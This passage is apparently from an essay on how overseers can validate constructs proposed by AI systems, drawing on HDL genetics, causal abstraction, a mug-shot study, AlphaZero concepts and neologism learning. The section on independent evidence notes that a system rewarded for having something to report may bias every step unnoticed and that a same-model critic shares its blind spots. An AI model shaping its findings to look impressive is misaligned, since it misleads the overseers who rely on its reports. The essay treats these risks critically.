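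The same rule applies to the five-gene average that Kosmos proposed as a measure of a cell's capacity to respond to DNA damage. A laboratory could raise the activity of one gene at a time, always raising the average by the same amount, and check whether the p53 response changes equally each time.

However, someone who knows the effects can always construct a sum that passes. In the invented example, 2 × LDL − HDL passes because raising it by one unit adds 0.01 to the risk, whichever combination of changes in LDL and HDL produces the increase. But this sum is only the risk formula multiplied by 100, and nothing in the blood corresponds to it. Franklin-Hall objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) that the interventionist account puts no effective constraints on which variables people may use. Woodward defends several criteria for preferring some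 variables to others in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015). In practice, an overseer can guard against such constructs by testing them on a second outcome that was not used to choose their weights.

### HDL cholesterol as a cause

Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL should remove the ambiguity, and for LDL it largely has. 2 Minute Medicine's *Reducing LDL-C reduces subsequent cardiovascular risk* summarises an analysis of 49 trials, with 312,175 participants, that compared ways of lowering LDL. For each 1 mmol/L reduction, the risk of major vascular events fell by 23 per cent with statins and by 25 per cent with other established treatments. In Campbell's (2026) interview *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the cardiologist Kausik Ray counts five biological pathways through which lowering LDL has brought benefits. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran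 reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (November 2026) reports that adding a newer LDL-lowering drug to standard treatment reduced cardiovascular events.

HDL looked just as promising in population studies. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL was associated with 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62). But people with high HDL differ from others in many ways. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, used *Mendelian randomisation* to address this problem. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so inheriting a variant that raises HDL resembles being randomly assigned to higher HDL for life.

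They studied a variant of the LIPG gene that about 2.6 per cent of people carry. It raised HDL by 0.29 standard deviations without noticeably changing other risk factors. If HDL protected people as much as the population studies suggested, carriers should have had an odds ratio of:

0.62^0.29 = 0.87

The observed figure was 0.99 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), based on 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not. A score combining 14 variants gave 0.93 per standard deviation of HDL (0.68 to 1.26). A similar score for LDL gave 2.13, so the method could detect a cause.

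Drug trials provided similar evidence. The commentary *CANHEART* reports that niacin and drugs called CETP inhibitors raised HDL but failed to improve patients' outcomes in several large randomised trials. A later CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, modestly reduced coronary events, but it also lowered LDL, so its success is weak evidence that raising HDL helps. Interest in these drugs now centres on lowering LDL. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports a proposal to use them for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL targets.

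The earlier study of the LIPG variant was too small to rule out a modest benefit, though it had seemed to show that HDL is a marker of low risk and does nothing itself. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, re-examined the variant using data on 122,733 people with coronary disease, about six times as many cases as before. The odds ratio was 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95), or 0.64 per standard deviation of HDL, almost exactly what the population studies had found.

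But variants of two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, also raise HDL, and people who carried them had *more* coronary disease, with an odds ratio of 1.28 per standard deviation for each gene. So HDL has the same defect as total cholesterol, because the effect of raising it depends on how it is raised.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that the amount of cholesterol in HDL particles is a proxy for the rate at which the particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls, which researchers did not measure. The LIPG variant may speed up this removal, while the LCAT and LIPC variants leave more cholesterol in the particles without removing more from the arteries. The commentary *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships* finds this explanation consistent with what biologists know about HDL but says it still needs direct experimental evidence. If the explanation is right, drug developers spent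 years raising the wrong quantity, and the removal rate would be a better construct than the HDL level.

### Matching a summary to its parts

Computer scientists who study *causal abstraction*, the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one, have stated the interventionist requirement exactly. They use a function, τ, that converts detailed values into the value of a summary variable, as addition converts LDL and HDL into a total. The summary is consistent if any two detailed settings with the same summary value have the same effect on the outcome Y:

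if τ(x₁) = τ(x₂), then P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂))

The expression "do(x₁)" means setting the detailed variables to x₁, rather than observing them at that value. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) states a closely related requirement that changing the details and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then making the matching change to the summary.

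Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give an example with three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The chance that the insurer approves a claim is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. "Cheap" fails the test because moving a customer to a cheap plan could make the chance of approval either 0.9 or 0.1. If we regroup the same plans and call plans 1 and 3 "generous", the new variable passes, because either one gives a chance of 0.9.

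Xia and Bareinboim's condition is stricter than the formula above because the result must match in each individual case as well as on average. If plans 1 and 3 both approve nine claims in ten but reject different ones, "generous" satisfies the formula but fails the stricter condition. The average may be enough for a regulator comparing plans, but a customer with a particular illness needs to know which claims each plan rejects.

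They also warn that people usually assume consistency without checking it, and that compressing data without regard to consistency will probably break it. This is a concern for variables that neural networks learn. For example, a network trained to predict approvals from past data could learn "cheap" as a feature if most of the cheap plans in those data were plan 2.

An inconsistent summary may still be worth keeping if its users specify how they will change it. Xia and Bareinboim treat a change to the summary as a mixture of detailed changes. If "cheap" means plan 1 for 80 per cent of customers and plan 2 for the rest, the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, but this figure applies only to that mixture. Users can also limit which changes are permitted, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) includes such limits in its formal definition of abstraction. *Compositional Abstraction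 Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) uses the example of cholesterol, where replacing LDL and HDL with their total introduces less error if doctors change the total only by prescribing diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL.

Averaging can even obscure which variable is the cause. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes two variables, each an average of two quantities. One quantity in the first average influences one in the second, but the influence between the remaining two runs the other way. For example, heavier workloads might lengthen waiting times in a hospital's emergency department, while longer waits in its clinic create more work because patients phone to complain. An AI agent averages each measure across the two departments. A manager who can only hire staff for the emergency department will find that average workload affects average waiting time, while one who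 can only shorten waits at the clinic will find that average waiting time affects average workload. Both are right, because the direction depends on which changes they can make.

### When nobody can intervene

Researchers cannot carry out some interventions, such as moving the moon or rerunning a war, but Woodward's account requires only that people can work out what an ideal intervention would do. Dong repeats Woodward's example of doubling the moon's distance from the earth. Newtonian mechanics predicts that the moon's tidal pull would fall to an eighth of its current strength, although no physically possible way of moving the moon would meet the conditions for an ideal intervention. This argument depends on a theory that people already trust for other reasons, and a newly proposed construct usually lacks one.

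Sometimes circumstances change a variable almost as a trial would, which is called a *natural experiment*. In the 1850s many doctors blamed cholera on bad air, a construct that predicted the disease fairly well because foul-smelling districts had more cholera. In 1854 two water companies supplied neighbouring houses in parts of London, and only one still drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames. The physician John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by that company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. Neighbours breathed the same air, so bad air could not explain the difference. The comparison assumes that the two companies' customers did not differ in some other way that affected their risk of cholera.

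An *instrument* is something that shifts the construct without fully controlling it, like the genetic variants for HDL. Voight and colleagues list three requirements. The instrument must be associated with the construct, must be unrelated to confounding factors, and must affect the outcome only through the construct. If these hold and the effect is steady, the calculation is a division:

effect of the construct = instrument's effect on the outcome / instrument's effect on the construct

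Suppose patients are assigned to surgeons by chance, and some surgeons send their patients to an exercise class before the operation while others don't. If the patients sent to the class score 4 points higher on recovery reserve on average and go home a day earlier, the estimate is that each point shortens the stay by a quarter of a day. This estimate is wrong if the class also shortens stays in another way, such as by teaching patients to manage the stairs at home.

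Data can directly confirm only the first requirement. The third often fails in genetics. Thomas and colleagues found that 30 per cent of the variants affecting blood fats also affected body mass, diabetes or blood pressure. When two instruments give opposite results, as the LIPG and LCAT variants do for HDL, either the construct has no definite effect or one of the instruments affects the outcome by another route. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. Thomas and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the LCAT variants seemed to change nothing they measured except HDL.

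An instrument may also change a construct in a different way from a doctor's treatment. Genetic evidence had long supported a particle called lipoprotein(a) as a cause of heart disease. In November 2026 the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that a drug had lowered it by 78 per cent in a trial of more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease, without changing how soon they had heart attacks, strokes or other major events. Ray told Campbell that he still thinks lipoprotein(a) is a cause, but that lowering it may help only some patients, only before disease develops, or only after longer treatment. These suggestions are reasonable, since a variant acts from birth and the drug acted for a few years in people who were already ill. But a supporter of almost any construct could make similar suggestions after a failed trial, so each needs its own trial. For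 a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to patients like these, the failed trial is better evidence than the genetic findings.

An overseer can also detect inconsistency without intervening by comparing several environments. In Xia and Bareinboim's insurance example, one company mostly sells plan 1 to customers who want a cheap plan, and the other mostly sells plan 2. An analyst who sees only the labels "cheap" and "expensive" will find that cheap plans lead to approval 74 per cent of the time at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. For expensive plans, the figure is 90 per cent at both. The difference suggests that "cheap" includes plans with different effects on approval, provided that the companies do not affect approvals in some other way. If both companies sold the cheap plans in the same proportions, the figures would match and the analyst would miss the problem.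 An overseer should therefore choose environments where different things are likely to underlie the construct.

### Socioeconomic status and other summaries

Socioeconomic status, the index of salary, education and neighbourhood, would almost certainly fail this test. A pay rise, a degree and a move to a quieter street might all raise a person's status by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect them to affect blood pressure equally. GDP probably fails for many outcomes too. A critic can fairly object that a test is too strict if it rejects constructs that whole disciplines depend on.

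The usual reply is that these constructs serve as summaries rather than causes. Researchers use socioeconomic status to describe who falls ill, to compare similar groups, or to decide where a new clinic is most needed. None of these uses requires that raising someone's status have a definite effect. A government that wants to improve health by raising status still has to choose between wages, schools and housing, so it needs to know the effect of each.

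Socioeconomic status may still protect health as a whole even though its parts differ, because people with more money, knowledge or connections can use whichever of these helps them at the time. This would mean that the parts can substitute for one another, which researchers can test by comparing what happens when each of them rises.

Dong is more lenient about inconsistency, since almost every broad variable has some. Broad variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases, so a little ambiguity can be worth tolerating. Biodiversity, for example, tends to go with stable ecosystems, but two habitats with the same number of species can differ in stability because the species interact differently. Dong suggests that biodiversity may still count as a cause of stability among ecosystems with similar interactions. An overseer can apply the same standard by asking for the range of effects.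 Doctors could work with recovery reserve if raising it by a point shortened a stay by 0.2 to 0.3 days, depending on how it was raised, but not if some methods lengthened the stay.

Constructs can also be ambiguous because people disagree about what they include. Dong's main example is race. Some scholars see race as biological, others as social and others as a mixture, so they would disagree about what changing it would involve, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Constructs that a language model names in words can have the same problem. One rubric for "economic policy uncertainty" might count only disputes over taxes and tariffs, while another also counts close elections. A government that fixed tax rates for ten years could reduce uncertainty under the first rubric but leave much of it untouched under the second. Until the overseer and the agent agree on a rubric, there is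 no single answer to how reducing uncertainty would affect investment.

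## Whether people can understand and correctly name the construct

Even when a construct predicts well in new data, an overseer may see only a list of numbers inside a network. Someone then has to work out what the numbers respond to and describe it in words, and everyone who uses the construct later will rely on that description. Economists have tried this with photographs of defendants, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to teach a chess program's concepts to grandmasters.

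### Photographs of defendants

Within two days of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan studied about 52,000 of these decisions from one county in North Carolina, where judges jailed 23 per cent of defendants. They trained a network to predict the decision from the mug shot alone.

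The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in judges' decisions that was predictable from all the data. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention and the quarter with the lowest. They differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The network predicts what judges do, not what defendants will do. Given one jailed and one released defendant, it gives the jailed one the higher prediction only 62.5 per cent of the time.

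Race, age, sex, skin colour and facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as looking trustworthy, explained only part of the network's predictions, and people could not see what explained the rest. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed participants pairs of real mug shots, matched for sex, race and rough age, and paid them for correct answers. Participants picked the jailed defendant 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

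Two real faces differ in so many ways that comparing them gives little idea of what the network responds to. Highlighting the most important pixels doesn't help much either. For a network that predicts age, almost the whole face is highlighted, and the highlighting doesn't show how the face would have to change to look older. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore altered the faces. Changing pixels solely to raise the prediction soon produces something that is not a face, so they trained an image generator on mug shots and restricted their changes to faces it could produce. In one resulting pair, two versions of the same artificial face have predicted chances of detention of 13 and 41 per cent.

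The first test of the procedure used a known feature, age. Participants saw faces altered so that a network rated them as older or younger. Without being told what the difference was, they chose the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### Separate people to name and to check

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not name the detention feature themselves, because of what they call the Rorschach test problem. People shown an ink blot see what they already have in mind. If the researchers had named the feature after looking at the altered faces, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them.

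54 paid participants each looked at 50 pairs of altered faces, guessed which face had the higher prediction, and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. They then described the difference in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 per cent of the participants named how well groomed the person looked. Participants who had seen mostly different pairs named it almost as often, so the agreement did not come from a few striking pictures.

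Next, 343 other people rated real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The network's prediction tended to be lower for defendants they rated as better groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan then trained a new network on jailed and released defendants who matched on grooming, and repeated the procedure with 52 new participants. This time about 22 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a wide, round or full face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

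Both features also predicted judges' decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the lightest. Ludwig and Mullainathan kept 19,009 cases sealed until a journal accepted their paper, and the main findings held up in those cases too. When they asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race.

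Having different people propose and check the names largely solves the Rorschach problem, but it does not show how much of the network's pattern the names cover. Grooming and heavy-facedness together account for 6 per cent of the variation in the predictions. Adding every feature known from earlier research raises this to 27 per cent. The rest may be noise or features that nobody has named.

Grooming also overlaps with older constructs. When Ludwig and Mullainathan allowed for the known features, its association with judges' decisions fell by almost half, to the edge of statistical significance, while the association for heavy-facedness barely changed. And people agree on the word "well-groomed" more than on who deserves it. Two people's ratings of the same face correlated only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each face in their main test data, which gives a reliability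 of:

11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14) = 0.64

That is enough to compare large groups of defendants, but one lawyer's impression that a client looks well groomed is a poor measure of the study's variable.

### What remains unproved about judges

Once the features had names, Ludwig and Mullainathan could test whether changing them affects decisions. They randomly altered artificial faces to look more or less groomed, or heavier or lighter, and paired each face with a randomly chosen criminal record. Participants then decided, as if they were the judge, whether to jail each defendant. For the same record, they were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. These effects were as large as those of moving a defendant up the scale of predicted rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively.

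Because the researchers assigned the faces at random, a defendant's record or confident manner in court cannot explain this result. But the participants were not judges, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. Making a face look groomed may also change something else about it.

For real decisions, the main worry is that grooming is correlated with something else judges notice, such as drug use, poor mental health or poverty. The associations remained after controlling for drug arrests and for how poor or unwell defendants looked, though raters judged appearance only from photographs. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that only an experiment in real courts could settle the question, and suggest one that improves defendants' grooming before their hearings. So far, their study has shown that grooming and heavy-facedness predict detention, but not that they have a definite effect on it,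 as the interventionist standard requires.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a concept that people do not already have, because participants must supply the name. This limit matters more for validating constructs proposed by AI systems than for their subject.

### Teaching chess concepts by example

The AI system AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the system's network encodes many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues looked for ones they don't.

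AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. At each step of a continuation, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, v, that would give the chosen continuation a score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

For example, if the state is (5, 2, 1) in the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 4) in a rejected one, a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives scores of 5 and 3. Among the lists of weights that satisfy the condition, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. As written, it would pick all zeros, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the scores. The resulting list is a *concept vector*, a guess at why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used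 only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of these vectors were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. This "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

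The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's positions than to the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, so about 17 out of every 1,000 would survive both filters. Because the filter compares a concept only with the games people have played, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

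The human pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous, and the numbers of puzzles follow from the percentages and totals that Schut and colleagues report:

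| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The fourth player improved by one puzzle. If nobody had learned anything and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, which would happen by luck only a few times in a hundred if all the puzzles were equally hard.

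The grandmasters may not have improved because they learned the concepts. The second set of puzzles was different from the first, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and there was no control group. The grandmasters might also have learned AlphaZero's general style, for instance that it often chooses a slow manoeuvre over an immediate attack, without learning any particular concept. To rule out both explanations, a control group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then take the same test, with half of each group getting the two sets of puzzles in reverse order. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for the student program, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept. They later described the human study as preliminary and small.

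*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) adds another useful control, a placebo explanation, in an experiment on teaching chess to ordinary learners. It compared learners who got no explanation of the recommended moves, a placebo explanation, or an explanation they could act on, and then tested all of them on new positions. The placebo group matters because people may feel they understand something merely because somebody explained it.

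### Knowing a concept without a name for it

One grandmaster's comments suggest some real understanding. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's defences. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line explained why provoking the pawn move helped. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept failed, and a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying its play missed the right move in a later one.

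None of this gave the concepts names. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, a description that would fit many chess games.

Even an established name may fit a network's concept only in familiar cases. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested vectors for concepts that players already have names for. A vector for "knight outposts", squares from which the opponent cannot easily drive a knight, recognised them with 83.6 per cent accuracy in ordinary chess, but with only 72.4 per cent in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The vector evidently relied partly on the usual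 surroundings of an outpost. An overseer checking a name should therefore include cases where the name still applies but the setting is unusual.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people could coin new words if existing ones mislead. Its example is a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and which the researchers who found it called a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a marked word, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, so that readers expect it to differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

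Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long enough description in ordinary words might do the same job as a new word, but they compare this to describing a house every time you wanted to mention one. Short words also combine, as in "houseboat". They also think that as models improve, machine concepts are more likely to diverge from human ones than to match them, once machines can do things that people cannot.

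A new word avoids false associations, but people can't learn what it means from the word alone. If Kosmos had called the Mechanistic Ranking Score "K7", geneticists would have expected less of it, but they would still have had to read the formula to understand it.

Hewitt and colleagues teach the new word to a language model first. They add it to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent the word until prompts containing it produce the intended kind of response. In most trials, they taught the model a human concept. For example, Gemma, a Google model, nearly always answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, but a new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

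One trial went in the other direction, using a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. When the prompt asked for an extremely good answer in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for the reverse. One of the "not good" answers was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. A person can learn a little about the word's meaning from this, namely that Gemma rates its own refusals poorly.

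In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can explain such words. They trained words for seven behaviours, including flattery and answering in one sentence. They then asked the model what each word meant, put its answer into the prompt in place of the word, and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83 per cent, and the first one-word synonym it offered closed 25 per cent. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, although the word itself worked fully.

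Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. An English speaker would not take "give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes such words as consistent for the model but nearly meaningless to people. So a definition can pass the plug-in test without helping people understand the construct, and agreement between two models on a name does not show that people will understand it.

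In the seven trials, mistakes were easy to spot because the researchers already knew what each word was supposed to mean. They would be harder to spot with a truly new construct, because nobody would know the correct meaning in advance.

An overseer can run the plug-in test on people instead. For recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, doctors who have never seen the scores could read the agent's definition, "a bodily capacity to recover from strain", and rank patients by it. If their ranking barely matched the scores, the name would be wrong. A match would be weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors would rank frail patients low, and the wards' reading schedules give those patients low scores anyway. Frail patients on wards that take readings often would be a better test, because doctors who go by the definition would rank them low, but many of their scores would be high.

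### Whether successful teaching is evidence

Schut and colleagues treat teachability as a sign that a concept is useful and meaningful. This is partly right. If a construct's examples had nothing in common, people could not learn from them to recognize new ones, so success on new examples is evidence that the examples share something.

But people can learn to recognise an artefact as easily as anything else. A nurse who studied enough charts could learn to tell high recovery reserve from low, because charts from wards that take fewer readings look sparser. The nurse might classify every new case correctly and still wrongly believe, as the agent does, that the classification was based on the patients' physical condition.

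The student program had a similar weakness. It scored well by choosing the same moves as AlphaZero, so if AlphaZero had a bad habit, a student that copied it would have scored better. This is a small risk in chess, because games have winners and AlphaZero plays better than any human. Game results also show over time whether people have learned something worthwhile. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues finding that human Go players improved after the program AlphaGo introduced unconventional strategies. Researchers have no comparable results against which to check a construct like "economic policy uncertainty".

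Ideas can also be easy to teach but wrong, like the theory that bad air caused cholera. And some true ideas are hard to accept, as Shechtman found with quasi-periodic crystals. Suppose people can learn 80 per cent of real constructs and 60 per cent of constructs that follow a pattern but are misleading. Successful teaching then multiplies the odds that a construct is real by 80/60, or about 1.3. If real constructs are harder to learn than misleading ones, and people can learn only 40 per cent of them, successful teaching lowers the odds, multiplying them by 40/60. These rates are invented, and no one seems to have measured the actual ones.

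Keeping only the ideas that can be taught may therefore discard the most unfamiliar discoveries. Some of the 97.6 per cent of vectors that Schut and colleagues rejected could have been sound ideas that were too advanced for the student.

People's failure to understand a construct is also weak evidence about whether it is valid. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention a finding that people could not distinguish explanations of a trained network from explanations of an untrained one. They suggest that either the explanations are alike or our ways of judging them cannot capture machine concepts. The second reading is possible, but an AI system's defenders could use it to excuse any empty construct. Before taking it seriously, an overseer should ask for another test that the trained network passes and the untrained one fails.

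Understanding a construct is valuable mainly because it lets people make predictions that could turn out to be false, and the results of testing those predictions are the evidence about whether the construct is valid. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of the hypothesis that skin colour affects detention. Someone who understands it can ask whether skin colour also affects whom the police stop, and whether the effect is weaker at night, when officers cannot see skin colour as well. In their own study, nobody could have checked whether poverty explained the results until the pattern had a name.

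### Illusions of understanding

People are poor judges of how much they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can make this worse, and fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". As *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* summarises their argument, scientists who use AI to model something may overestimate how well they understand it. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. They may also assume that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects those of its developers and its training data.

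The mug-shot study shows how each of these mistakes could happen, even in careful work. A reader who remembers only "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" may feel that they understand the network, though the two names account for 6 per cent of the variation in its predictions. The network's input did not include the police report or the arguments in court, so searching through more photographs would not reveal their influence. "Well-groomed" is a judgement by paid online workers, who may have their own prejudices about beards or hairstyles.

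On the opposing view, people need not understand or name a variable if it works. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe research by Pierson and colleagues in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than doctors could. The network evidently detects damage that medicine does not yet recognise, but the researchers could not identify it. It would be hard to tell patients that a scan supports their account of their pain but that nobody may use it until someone names the damage. We also do not demand explanations from human experts, who often cannot say why they noticed something.

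That argument is strong as long as the variable is used only for the task it was tested on. But people who don't know what the network detects can't foresee which changes, such as a new X-ray machine, will make the variable unreliable. They can still use it safely if outcomes are known quickly and someone keeps comparing them with the predictions.

Messeri and Crockett's warning applies more strongly to a variable that people wrongly think they understand. Doctors who rely on "recovery reserve" may stop checking it because they think they already know why it works, whereas doctors who rely on "variable 212" know they have only its record to go on and so have a reason to keep checking.

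## Keeping the evidence independent of the system that made the proposal

A construct's record of correct predictions is weaker evidence if the system that proposed the construct also compiled the record. One AI system can now choose the data, define the variable, run the analysis and write the argument for the result. A mistake at one step can then pass unnoticed through all the others. If developers reward the system for having something to report, that incentive can also influence every step without being noticed.

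### One system in every role

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset without a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, interprets the output and uses that interpretation to propose the next hypothesis, up to 500 times. In the paper's experiments, one language model, GPT-4o, did all of this.

The same model also determined which results were interesting. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks again after showing it the test result. Suppose it answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. The system calculates:

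belief before = (1 + 2) / (2 + 10) = 0.25
belief after = (1 + 2 + 9) / (2 + 20) = 0.55

The belief has crossed 0.5, so the system counts the result as surprising and searches more in that direction. But a bug in the code can also produce a surprising result, and the system would reward it as it would a discovery. Part of the system critiques the code, but a critic built on the same model may miss the same bugs.

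Of the results classed as surprising for the model, 67 per cent also surprised the experts who looked at them. This suggests that what is new to the model is often new to experts, but false results can surprise experts too.

A single mistake could likewise affect all the evidence for recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score. If the agent had treated missing night-time readings as normal, it would probably have repeated the mistake in each later analysis, and ten analyses that agreed would have been little better evidence than one.

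### A DNA pattern and its disputed origin

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding by agents running on the company's language model, Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

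One report described a known enzyme from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The agents found that the enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic called the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and compared it to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on that material. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that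 it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) summarises the exchange.

According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same but accepted that he could not show anyone had taken his. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. No outsiders can yet compare the two bodies of work.

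Other biologists can look for the repeats in the DNA, so the dispute has little bearing on whether they exist. It does affect how much evidence there is that they are worth attention. If Claude learned nothing from Mestre's drafts, two groups noticed the same pattern separately; otherwise, one discovery was reported twice. Whether Claude learned from the drafts also affects how far an overseer should trust its next proposal, on a subject where no specialist has been sharing drafts with it.

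Anthropic's descriptions of the human contribution differ. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes a search "without human intervention" followed by a phase in which the human authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. Only the first phase, therefore, shows what the agents did alone.

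*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, uses transcripts of the agents' sessions as evidence. The transcripts show Claude identifying this family of reverse transcriptases by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Both findings make it plausible that Claude could have spotted the pattern without having seen it before. But the transcripts cover only the sessions, so they cannot show what the model learned in training.

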